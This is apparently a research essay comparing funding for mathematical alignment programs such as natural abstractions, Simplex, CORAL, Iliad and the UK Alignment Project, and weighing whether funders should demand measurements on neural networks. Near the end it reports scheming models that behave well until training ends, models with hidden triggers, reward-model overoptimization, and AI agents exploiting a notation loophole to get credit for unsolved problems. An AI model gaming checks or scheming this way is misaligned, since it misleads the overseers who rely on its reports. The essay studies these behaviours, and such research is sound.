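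Researchers can test the hypothesis by giving a vision model some pictures and a language model their captions. Each model turns each of its inputs into a list of numbers, which specifies a point in a space. They then check whether the two sets of points form similar patterns.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity measures make large models look more alike than they are. Large models produce a longer list of numbers for each picture, and when the lists are long compared with the number of pictures, even unrelated patterns look somewhat similar. Large models also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, more layers mean more chances of a lucky match.

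To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and redid the comparison each time. They counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures.

Before the correction, one standard measure of overall similarity between language and vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. The correction reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for a measure based on neighbours stayed near 0.85. For each picture, Gröger and colleagues found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then counted how many matched. Chance would produce an overlap of about 1 per cent. Comparisons between video and language models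 gave similar results, provided the video models were large enough.

So two models may agree that a picture of a spaniel belongs near certain other dogs without agreeing on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) questions whether the important difference is one of scale. It points out that the neighbour measure also compares relations between points, while the measures of overall pattern depend on geometry, and argues that the relations are what converge.

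Either result fits the natural abstraction hypothesis reasonably well. A concept such as "dog" groups things together, so models that share it should often agree about which things are neighbours. But these comparisons did not test for mediation or redundancy, and networks could agree for other reasons. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses two such reasons. Training may favour simple representations, and the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations may work.

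*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar patterns also don't prove that two networks represent the same thing. If most photographs of cows include grass, two vision models might both learn "cow or grassy field", and both their neighbours and their mistakes would match. A developer who wanted to use such a concept as an AI's goal would need to know that it meant "cow".

Training on human data also makes natural abstractions harder to test. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* cites studies that found structured representations of numbers, days of the week and months of the year inside language models. But weeks are a human invention, and language models learned about them from human writing. The studies are therefore good evidence that people and current networks share some concepts, but weaker evidence that an alien, or an AI trained without human text, would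 develop them too.

Comparisons with brains could help test the natural abstractions hypothesis, since people don't learn most of their concepts from internet text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines whether the factors that should make language models converge also make them more like human brains. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) studies whether networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity become more like one another, and like vision and language models, as they improve. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to networks that predict the results of actions, which are closer to the agents that worry alignment researchers.

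Networks don't always converge on the same representations. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks on a mathematical task and found that the networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same design and the same order of training data. A supporter of natural abstractions could accept this result, because the task had little to do with the physical world.

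### A program with roots in agent foundations

Wentworth became interested in abstraction through agent foundations. An agent's goals usually concern things like apples or music, not the position of every particle, so a mathematical account of goals needs to include what apples and music are. In the 2022 AXRP interview, Wentworth presented natural abstractions as a way to understand agency, and discussed bacteria and financial markets as possible examples of agents. The goals of the 2023 plan still included resolving confusions about both agency and abstraction, but its immediate purpose was to make interpretability work reliably.

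After the image editor failed, Wentworth and Lorell returned to several of MIRI's old subjects. In 2024 they worked on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and on what kind of mathematical object human values are. They also produced a version of natural latents for Solomonoff inductors, idealised learners that consider every possible computer program.

Former MIRI researchers have moved towards work on abstraction. Shallow Review's list of recent work on the subject includes Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, an article about it by Abram Demski, and a paper on causality between levels of abstraction by Scott Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Lang and others. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat are now on Resolution's agent foundations team. The natural abstractions program is closer to agent foundations in its methods and people than it is to ARC or Timaeus.

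The program moved towards experiments until early 2024 and has since moved back towards theory. Wentworth still wants practical products that would show whether the theory works, but also thinks researchers can't say much about a network's representations until they understand which patterns in the world it might represent. At the end of 2024 Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome from AI below 50 per cent, and estimated that the two of them would need to work three or four times faster to be on track.

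### Contact with neural networks

The program reaches grade one because it predicts that networks trained on the real world will share many human concepts. This prediction is looser than those of singular learning theory, because a claim about "most" learners allows many exceptions. If a network lacks some human concept, a defender can also reply that the concept wasn't natural.

The program barely reaches grade two, and no result qualifies for grade three. Wentworth's test on image generators measured something loosely based on the theory, and the editor depended on finding natural latents in a network, but neither produced measurements like those ARC and Timaeus have published. The work on shared representations is much stronger, but it measures whether models represent the same inputs as neighbours, not whether they contain natural latents.

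LTFF and SFF both paid for the work behind the 2025 theorem. SFF made its awards to Wentworth and Lorell after Wentworth publicly called the image editor a failure, so these funders did not require success on a real network.

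## Testing the explanations on further cases

The rival explanations came from studying natural abstractions and the other three programs, so programs outside those four are a fairer test of the explanations.

If funding depends on closeness to deep learning, a theory whose quantities researchers have measured in neural networks should attract money even when its founders are newcomers, and a purely abstract one should have trouble getting money from any donor. If funding depends on reputation, the founders' standing should matter more than their subject. If agent foundations declined mainly because MIRI gave up on it, similar work at other organizations should have survived. If funding depends on timing, most mathematical programs should have done better in 2025 and 2026, whatever they studied.

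### Simplex

Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded Simplex to apply computational mechanics to transformers. Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies the limits of prediction. It distinguishes learning how a process works from working out what state the process is in now.

Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin flip (0 or 1), and repeats this forever. Someone who starts reading at a random moment gives each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are the reader's belief state, and the reader updates them by Bayes' rule after each new symbol. A reader who first sees 01 knows that the coin flip comes next. A reader who first sees 10 thinks the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both readers think the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the first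 is certain that the symbol after that will be 0, while the second gives this a 25 per cent chance.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that even a network trained only to guess the next symbol would keep these two beliefs apart. They trained small transformers on the output of such machines, recorded the activations, and checked whether they could recover the correct belief state linearly, with each probability computed as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

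For one machine with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues found nearly the same fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activations, where it emerged gradually during training. Shuffling the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs made the pattern collapse into the centre of the triangle. A second machine had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol. For that machine, differences between the true beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with only 31 per cent for differences between next-symbol predictions.

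*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to ordinary language models. It tested six public models, the largest with about 9 billion weights, on strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. Balcells and colleagues had designed 30 of the processes, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Late in the strings, a linear map from the activations at the best layer explained between 83 and 99 per cent of the variation in the belief states. The models also seemed to use this information. When Balcells and colleagues altered the part of the activations that held the belief, the predictions stayed about as good if the new value fitted the text, but became much worse if it belonged to an unrelated belief.

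These results have limits. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well, and the main model's predictions were typically only as accurate as those of a method that looks at the last three to five letters. Strings of Fs, Qs and Vs are also very unlike normal text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable in more realistic text and found that a model tracked it, but left unclear whether these beliefs are related to how models arrange concepts. Simplex therefore clearly reaches grade two, but nothing yet qualifies for grade three.

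Simplex's founders had little money when they published their first result. In a proposal on Manifund, Simplex described itself as two people who wanted to hire four researchers for a year. It had seed money from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and $30,000 in speculation grants through SFF. By August 2025 it was a grantee of the Astera Institute, according to *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), an interview in which Riechers says "We aren't doing theory for theory's sake". Astera has since advertised for scientists to join Simplex. Astera's *Research Scientist* puts the institute's endowment at more than $3 billion, but the amount it spends on Simplex isn't public.

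Simplex is the best case for the closeness explanation. Its founders had academic careers but no reputation in AI, and they had a measurement before they had significant funding. Reputation also played a part, because the post announcing the result was, by Simplex's account, the most upvoted of 2024 on the Alignment Forum. Working closely with neural networks can therefore attract funders partly by making newcomers well known.

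### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy leads CORAL, a research group counted earlier among the agent foundations recipients. MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda as an attempt to develop a mathematical theory of approximately rational agents with limited computing power. It draws on computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs to do nearly as well as possible. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy hopes to eventually prove that particular alignment methods will work under clearly stated assumptions.

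The mathematics is serious. One of Kosoy's colleagues presented a paper in 2025 at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory. But the theorems are about learners that the researchers define, not about what gradient descent produces, so the agenda does not reach grade one. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of problems the institute wanted to fund work on, cites Kosoy's work and asks for guarantees about agents that could run on the largest real computers, in place of theoretical stand-ins such as Solomonoff inductors. That would require finding a language for hypotheses in which an agent can calculate its best plan in a feasible time.

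If the closeness explanation is right, Kosoy should have had trouble finding money. Consistent with this, her Manifund request for a third researcher raised nothing, and SFF's $140,000 in 2025 was one of its smaller awards for agent foundations. But ALTER (2026), the Israeli nonprofit that pays Kosoy's salary, reports that AISI, Open Philanthropy and the British research agency ARIA will together fund her and her team until about the end of 2027. ALTER does not give the amounts or Open Philanthropy's reasons.

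So the funder that had turned down most agent foundations work paid for one of its most abstract branches. Todd wrote only that *most* of this work fell below the bar, and Kosoy's group is evidently an exception. The funding also fits the explanation based on MIRI's retreat. MATS lists Kosoy as a MIRI research associate, but her salary comes through another organisation, and her program continued after MIRI's own team left.

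### The UK's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a fund, so it allows a comparison of many theorists who went through the same procedure. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 awards in February 2026. By then, contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. More than 800 teams had applied, so about one in thirteen succeeded. For comparison, Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch.

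The fund set out to attract theorists. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a message to users of the proof checker Lean, Irving (2025) wrote that a core theme was to bring more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory into safety research. Irving linked to Timaeus's work as an example. The institute deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated.

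UK AISI and its partners have described eight of the awards individually. Three are in UK AISI's announcement, four are Canadian projects in Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) describes its own, an experimental study of whether models notice that someone is testing them. Another, from the nonprofit LawZero, is mainly a plan to build an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. The other six are largely theoretical, and four of them concern trained networks:

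- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method designed to reach solutions with known probabilities.
- Linglong Kong will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that misbehaves after release.
- Yonatan Kahn will generate data from simulated particle physics, where the true structure is known, to test theories of how networks learn.
- Bei Jiang will estimate the rates of failures too rare for ordinary tests of language models to catch. This is close to ARC's problem, but Jiang will use standard statistical tools.

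The remaining two are about incentives. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will apply the economics of rules and information to AI systems that remember or deliberately forget, and Zhijing Jin will look for game-theoretic guarantees about groups of AI agents. Those agents may run on neural networks, but a theorem about the game would apply to any players with the same options and goals.

ARC's award for its work on random networks makes five theoretical projects about networks and two about something else. The two become three if Kosoy's money from AISI came from the same fund, which ALTER does not specify. These projects are a small share of the 60 awards, and UK AISI picked its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, so the true proportion could be quite different. But a fund that required projects to involve networks would have rejected Bergemann and Morris, whose project UK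 AISI chose to publicize.

At least one donor had a reason to want theory that did not depend on today's networks. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution partly by the value of research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". OpenAI did not choose the projects, but its argument is nearly the opposite of the one in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

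The people who designed the fund probably influenced what it supported. UK AISI's learning-theory list includes the questions of whether the LLC can predict when a model will become dishonest, and whether susceptibilities can show which changes to the training data would alter its behaviour. The Alignment Forum version is credited to Edmund Lau, first author on the paper that introduced the LLC. Irving singled out Timaeus in August 2025 and helped start Resolution with Timaeus's researchers ten months later. These theorists could judge the mathematics, so they had less need than Open Philanthropy's staff for a measurement that an outsider could check.

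Prominent applicants also did well, as the reputation explanation predicts. LawZero's founder, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, sits on the fund's advisory board, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. His seat may not have affected the decision, since UK AISI reports that expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals.

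The fund's later history counts against timing as an explanation. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but UK AISI now considers a similar program unlikely in 2026. This public fund, which had been unusually open to theory, closed in a year when philanthropists had more money for theory.

### Iliad

Iliad trains mathematicians for alignment research and brings them together. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for its Agent Foundations 2026 conference, held at Carnegie Mellon University from 2 to 6 March for about 35 people. It was the third in the series, so agent foundations still had a community two years after MIRI's team left.

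Between August and December 2026, Iliad scheduled four introductory courses of three or four weeks and four research fellowships of roughly three months. It selects applicants by estimated mathematical strength and covers applied mathematics for alignment in general. The three fellowships it added late in the year are "fully funded", but Iliad (2026) does not name the funder, so we can't tell whether the funder wanted the training to lead to work on networks.

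Iliad justified its expansion by arguing that timelines are short, so new people should enter the field as soon as possible. Soares and Yudkowsky had used short timelines as a reason to stop supporting theory. So expecting advanced AI soon does not by itself determine whether someone will fund mathematics.

### The programs side by side

The table lists CORAL separately from the rest of agent foundations, and Resolution separately from Timaeus. "Support" means known grants for theory, excluding MIRI's general funding and the grant ARC returned.

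| Program | Contact with networks | Leaders' standing | Published results | Main known funders | Known support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade two, on small networks | Christiano is among the best known in the field | Estimates that beat sampling on random networks | SFF, Open Philanthropy, UK AISI | $3.9 million, plus a UK grant |
| Timaeus | Grade two, with a first result at grade three | Murfet left a tenured post; the others were little known at first | LLC measurements, a less biased reward model | Open Philanthropy, SFF | $3.9 million |
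| Resolution | Builds on Timaeus's work | Irving and Murfet are senior scientists | Too new to judge | Coefficient Giving | Up to $160 million |
| Natural abstractions | Grade one, barely grade two | Wentworth is well known among alignment researchers | A theorem on natural latents | LTFF, SFF | $0.9 million |
| Agent foundations | None | Several former MIRI researchers | Logical induction, work on self-modification | SFF, including Moskovitz's money | $3.1 million |
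| CORAL | None | Kosoy is known mainly among alignment theorists | Papers in learning theory | AISI and ARIA, Open Philanthropy, SFF | $140,000 from SFF; the rest isn't public |
| Simplex | Grade two, on language models | Scientists new to AI | Belief states in transformers | Astera, AISTOF, SFF | Mostly not public |
| Alignment Project's theory awards | Mixed | Many are professors | Too new to judge | UK government, OpenAI and others | Part of £27 million |
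| Iliad | Mixed | Some links to Timaeus | Mainly training | Not public | Not public |

Outside Coefficient Giving, there is little sign that contact with neural networks affected funding much. Wentworth and Lorell, who work on natural abstractions, made claims about networks and spent months trying to test them, yet they received less than a third as much as agent foundations from funders who backed both. Most of that difference probably reflects the number of recipients. The two natural abstractions researchers received an average of about $470,000 each, and the five agent foundations recipients, some of which are groups, received an average of about $630,000. SFF seems to have treated the two programs as much the same kind of work.

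At Coefficient Giving, contact clearly helped. The funder wrote it into its calls for proposals, and it supported Timaeus but has no known grant to Wentworth and Lorell. Contact was not a strict condition for initial funding, however, since Kosoy received funding without it. Tsimerman's institute was funded with a plan to work on real systems and a Fields Medal, and ARC was funded in 2022, before it had measured anything on a network. It would explain little to say that Coefficient Giving wants either measurements or very high standing, with Kosoy as an exception, because a rule with two alternatives and an exception would fit almost any list of grants.

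Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the other donors that its preference alone could make a subject look unfundable even when several of the others like it.

Contact with real networks explains the size of grants even less well than it explains entry. Timaeus had gone further than ARC in measuring real networks, but before 2026 the two had raised similar amounts. Such measurements may have helped make a grant as large as Resolution's conceivable, but Timaeus's contact with networks had not improved nearly enough to explain most of the grant's size.

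The other explanations also fail in some cases. Reputation does not explain why Simplex's little-known founders found a wealthy backer while Christiano's organisation received only moderate sums. Timing fits the growth of agent foundations and Iliad, but it does not explain why SFF gave nothing to ARC, Wentworth or Lorell in its 2026 round. MIRI's retreat explains why its researchers needed new employers, but not how the other programs were funded.

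Nine rows are far too few to measure how much each factor contributed. Even if contact had no connection with money, the research program with the most contact would have a one in six chance of being the richest of six (counting Resolution with Timaeus). The cases also aren't independent. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped launch Timaeus, co-wrote Simplex's first paper and helped organise the conference at Carnegie Mellon, so one person's contacts may have helped three of the programs.

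Programs that nobody funded are also missing, and those would be the most informative. A theorist who was turned down everywhere may have left the field without publishing anything. A broader survey would not fully solve this, because surveys cover work that people have written up. Arb Research, which compiles the Shallow Review, says the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Coefficient Giving could test the explanations much better from its own files, by comparing the theorists it rejected with those it accepted in the same year.

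## Whether demanding contact with networks selects better research

Coefficient Giving's preference for theories that connect to neural networks affected who got money, but it does not necessarily lead to better research. A theory can be easy to test and still be useless for safety, and a correct theory may be untestable until somebody builds the systems it describes.

### What tests can catch

Without tests, theorists can spend years working from assumptions that no real system meets and never find out. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues from the history of science that theory needs a huge base of evidence and constant exchange with practice. It proposes deliberately creating deception and similar problems in current models, under containment, and building a more general theory from the results. Measurements also help outsiders judge a theory.

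*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is sceptical even of ARC's theory, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". But most of that progress was in capability, which is easy to measure. Developers can see at once when a hack makes a model translate better, but if a hack teaches a model to hide a bad goal, the test results may look the same as if it had removed the goal.

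Agent foundations researchers also catch mistakes, by proving that plausible designs fail. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It first searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

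The reason is a statement P: "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0." If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true because the agent gets $5, and the second half would be true because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, P must then be provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

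Theorists found this flaw without an experiment, and the agent couldn't correct it by learning more. But the proof doesn't show that anyone will build such an agent. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future AI to run on formal logic. They compare agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering, and they want to replace the confused concepts that AI developers might otherwise rely on. This aim is reasonable, but without a deadline for showing that a better concept is useful, theorists could still work for years without useful results.

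Defenders of agent foundations also distrust tests. Demski and Garrabrant imagine judging a program only by its output, where 1 is safe and 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for an extremely long time before their first 0. To be certain that a program will never print 0, a tester would have to wait longer than the slowest such program of the same length takes to print its first 0, and this wait grows faster than any computable function of the length. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* makes a related point with a pyramid scheme, whose spokesperson says that every investor so far has received 144 per cent of their money back after two years.

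Both arguments are about watching behaviour from outside. An auditor could expose the pyramid scheme by reading its accounts, and Demski and Garrabrant say their problem would be easy if people could examine the code. ARC and Timaeus are trying to examine networks in a similar way. The arguments are therefore good reasons not to rely on ordinary safety tests, but they are also reasons to prefer theories that people can apply to a network's weights.

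### Christiano's outline from 2016

In 2016, before transformers existed, Christiano argued for working on neural networks because people might build very capable AI without any new ideas about how intelligence works. Christiano called this possibility prosaic AI. A large neural network might reproduce people's quick judgements, and developers could connect it to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and train the whole system by reinforcement learning. In 2026 Christiano considered this a good description of current AI and expected the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be no larger than those of the past ten years. If so, a theory that fits present methods should last long enough to be useful.

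The 2016 essay also gave an upper limit on how much researchers could lose by preparing for the wrong AI design. Suppose every possible design needed completely different alignment research, and the most likely one had a 25 per cent chance of being right. Researchers who worked only on that design would on average achieve a quarter as much as people who knew the right design in advance, so waiting for that knowledge could make research at most four times as productive. Christiano gave prosaic AI only a "reasonable chance", above 10 per cent, but thought that was enough to justify the work.

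This argument supports choosing problems about neural networks (grade one) much better than it supports insisting on measurements. Christiano thought having the finished AI to study might make researchers several times more efficient, but would not give them an approach if they had none. A funder who accepted this reasoning could have backed ARC in 2022 without waiting for measurements. The 2016 outline is also so loose that a theory tied to the details of that year's networks could have fitted it and still become obsolete when transformers arrived.

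### Research that is easy to measure

Wentworth thinks rewarding visible progress has filled the field with work on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

He imagines two newcomers. One spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's old problem, correctly concludes that she has no idea how to solve it, and leaves to work on governance. The other spends the time on debate between AI systems, gets some small but tangible results, and keeps receiving grants. Funders can see his results but not how much they help humanity survive, so the field fills up with people like him. Resolution's founders consider debate promising and would dispute the example, but the same process could occur whichever problem is easier to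 get results on.

Wentworth admits that the easy problems could be the right ones. A reviewer of the essay objected that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible attention to problems people can solve. He and the reviewer could both be right. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some lost keys are under the streetlight and a 90 per cent chance that they are in the dark park. If they are under the light, a search there finds them nine times in ten. If they are in the park, a search there finds them one time in fifty. A first search has a 9 per cent chance of success under the light and 1.8 per cent in the park, so it should start under the light. If it fails, a second search has about a 1 per cent chance under the light and 2 per cent in the park. The first researcher was therefore right to start with the easy problems, but a whole field shouldn't keep returning to them.

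Resolution's founders believe that something similar has happened at AI companies, where most safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", mostly purely empirical ones. They had reason to stress this because they were explaining why they had started an independent organisation, but they worry that urgent work on present models could narrow Resolution's research too. Resolution plans many experiments, so its founders object more to uniformity than to contact with networks. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving can cause uniformity by itself if it applies one standard to everyone.

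Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) gives a deeper reason to distrust convenient measurements. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people or machines start optimising for it. He imagines engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They reduce the correlation between the radio emissions and the signals to zero, but an eavesdropper still recovers information using more complicated statistics.

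Suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. Their correlation is zero, but anyone who picks up a 0 knows the signal, and anyone who picks up a 1 knows the signal is not 0. On average the leak reveals 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. If the engineers had required zero mutual information instead, no method of analysis could have recovered anything about the signal from the leak. Wentworth calls a definition that survives this kind of pressure a "True Name", and he wants one for goals, optimisers and other parts of agency.

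The engineers could measure correlation accurately, but they needed theory to know that it was the wrong thing to measure. Researchers who study networks can make the same mistake. One test is whether any value of the measured quantity would make a developer hold back a model. ARC's estimates of disastrous outputs would pass if they worked on large models. The LLC would fail by itself, because an honest model and a dishonest one could have the same value. Simplex's belief states show a network's predictions, but not its goals. These measurements may help researchers find goals later, but for now they show only that a theory describes something about networks.

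Wentworth writes that the "real acid test" of a True Name is to show both empirically and mathematically that systems fitting the definition behave as people expect. So he and the funders who want measurements disagree mainly about how soon to ask for them.

### Uses of agent foundations on real systems

The best-documented use of agent foundations on real networks also concerns Goodhart's law. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided its effects into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used these categories to interpret experiments at OpenAI.

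They wanted to know how hard developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to imitate it. In the simplest test, a language model wrote n answers and an imitator picked its favourite. The original reward model then gave that answer its true score, which on average followed the formula

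R = d(α − βd)

Here d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n), and α and β depend on the imitator. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the true score would peak at 1 with about 148 answers to choose from and fall to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

Regressional Goodhart happens when a measured score is the true score plus random noise, so that choosing the highest measured score partly selects for luck. If the true score and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, the true score should keep rising with the measured score, on average half as fast. In the experiments it eventually fell, so Gao and colleagues concluded that simple noise couldn't fully explain the results.

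The categories helped them rule out an explanation, but did not supply the formula or a better reward model. Researchers still cite the categories. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant when it describes how raising a measured reward can lower the true one.

Funders who choose research by its measured progress could run into the same problem. If measured progress is real progress plus luck, choosing more strictly should still lead to better research on average. Stricter selection would do harm if researchers began to pick projects because they were easy to measure, as Wentworth thinks they have. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment on grants.

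Agent foundations has also influenced later theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses Benya Fallenstein and colleagues' work on reflective oracles while developing a theory of agents that must predict one another. A Bayesian agent needs the true world among its hypotheses, but that world contains other, equally complicated agents. An idealised oracle that answers questions about the agents' own predictions avoids this difficulty, but developers can't add one to a network.

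A third possible contribution is Demski and Garrabrant's 2019 warning that training could produce a scheming system, which behaves well until it detects that training has ended. Experimenters have since built models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy listed such work among its favourite topics. But Open Philanthropy doesn't trace these experiments to agent foundations in its guide, and Demski and Garrabrant took the idea of a "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. No theorem from agent foundations changed how anyone trained or checked a network in any of these three cases.

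### Theories that came before their uses

Defenders of agent foundations often reply that useful theory can take a long time. *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the hoped-for theory of agents with Newton's *Principia* and with the Church–Turing thesis about what computers can do. *How theory can help AI safety*, from the agent foundations group Dovetail, cites Alan Turing and Claude Shannon as theorists who gave engineers reasons to pursue or abandon whole categories of work.

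Turing is the best of these examples. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, he showed that a single machine could do any calculation that any other could, given the right instructions, so engineers didn't need a different machine for each job. An electronic computer first ran a program from its own memory in 1948. A funder who demanded measurements on existing machines would have rejected Turing's paper. Newton and Shannon fit the argument less well, because Newton had detailed astronomical observations to explain and Shannon worked for a telephone company.

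William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had less luck with his 1867 proposal that atoms were rings and knots of swirling fluid in the ether, which physicists then believed filled space. The theory would have explained why atoms are so stable and come in fixed kinds, and British physicists worked on it for about two decades. It was about real atoms, but the mathematics was too hard for physicists to calculate numbers that anyone could check, even hydrogen's spectrum. They eventually abandoned both the theory and the ether, though the theory did encourage the mathematical study of knots.

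People remember Turing's paper much better than Kelvin's atoms, so a list of famous successes can't show how often untested theory pays off.

### Where the two sides disagree

The value of demanding contact with networks depends largely on how different future AI will be from current systems. In a discussion under *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, one participant points out that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists. Another agrees, but thinks many agent foundations researchers wrongly conclude that current systems reveal almost nothing about it. Christiano sees a difference in ability, but no conceptual gap, between a model that hacks a website to get a reward and one that would try to take over a government.

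A fair test would be to apply a method that works on today's networks, unchanged, to several later generations. If the method's predictions stayed accurate as designs changed, that would be good evidence for demanding contact with networks. If they failed once AI systems began to redesign themselves, abstract work on self-modification would look much more valuable.

The sides also disagree about what to do if time is short. *My research agenda in agent foundations* doesn't assume there will be enough time to develop the theory, but describes the theory as the best chance its author sees. Turing's idea took twelve years to become a working machine, whereas Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. An enforceable international agreement to stop training more capable models for a decade would make slow theory a much better investment. If AI systems took over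 most AI research within a year or two, a theory not yet applied to real networks would probably come too late, unless AI also sped up work on the theory.

AI can already make proofs much easier to produce, which makes an untested theory easier to pursue. But a valid proof may prove the wrong thing. Import AI (2026) describes a simulated mathematics conference in which some of Google DeepMind's AI agents exploited a loophole in the notation to get credit for problems they had not really solved. Other agents noticed the cheating and reported it. They could recognize it because the problems had a clear intended meaning. In agent foundations, where the definitions are still unsettled, a subtly wrong definition would be harder to spot.

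The case for untested theory would be stronger if AI systems proposed a definition of an agent that rival research groups adopted and that later led to a correct, surprising prediction about a trained network. If AI systems instead produced thousands of theorems that nobody could connect to anything, funders would have more reason to ask for measurements than they did when people had to write the proofs.
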